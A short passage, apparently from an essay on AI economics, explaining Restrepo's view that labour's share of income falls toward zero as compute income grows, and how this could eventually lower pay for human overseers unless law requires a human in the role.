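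Restrepo also expects labour's share of total income to shrink towards zero as compute grows. This can happen without any pay cuts. If wages and income from compute each total $1 trillion, and income from compute then grows to $99 trillion while wages stay the same, labour's share falls from half to 1 percent.

This limit on pay doesn't yet apply to most overseers, because no amount of today's compute can fully replace an expert's judgement of a five-year plan. It will start to apply in each field when an AI reviewer can do the overseer's whole job. A firm that could get equally good checks from a $5 agent-hour would have no reason to pay a person $100 for them. Where the law requires a human overseer, the limit wouldn't apply, and pay would depend on how many qualified people wanted the job.
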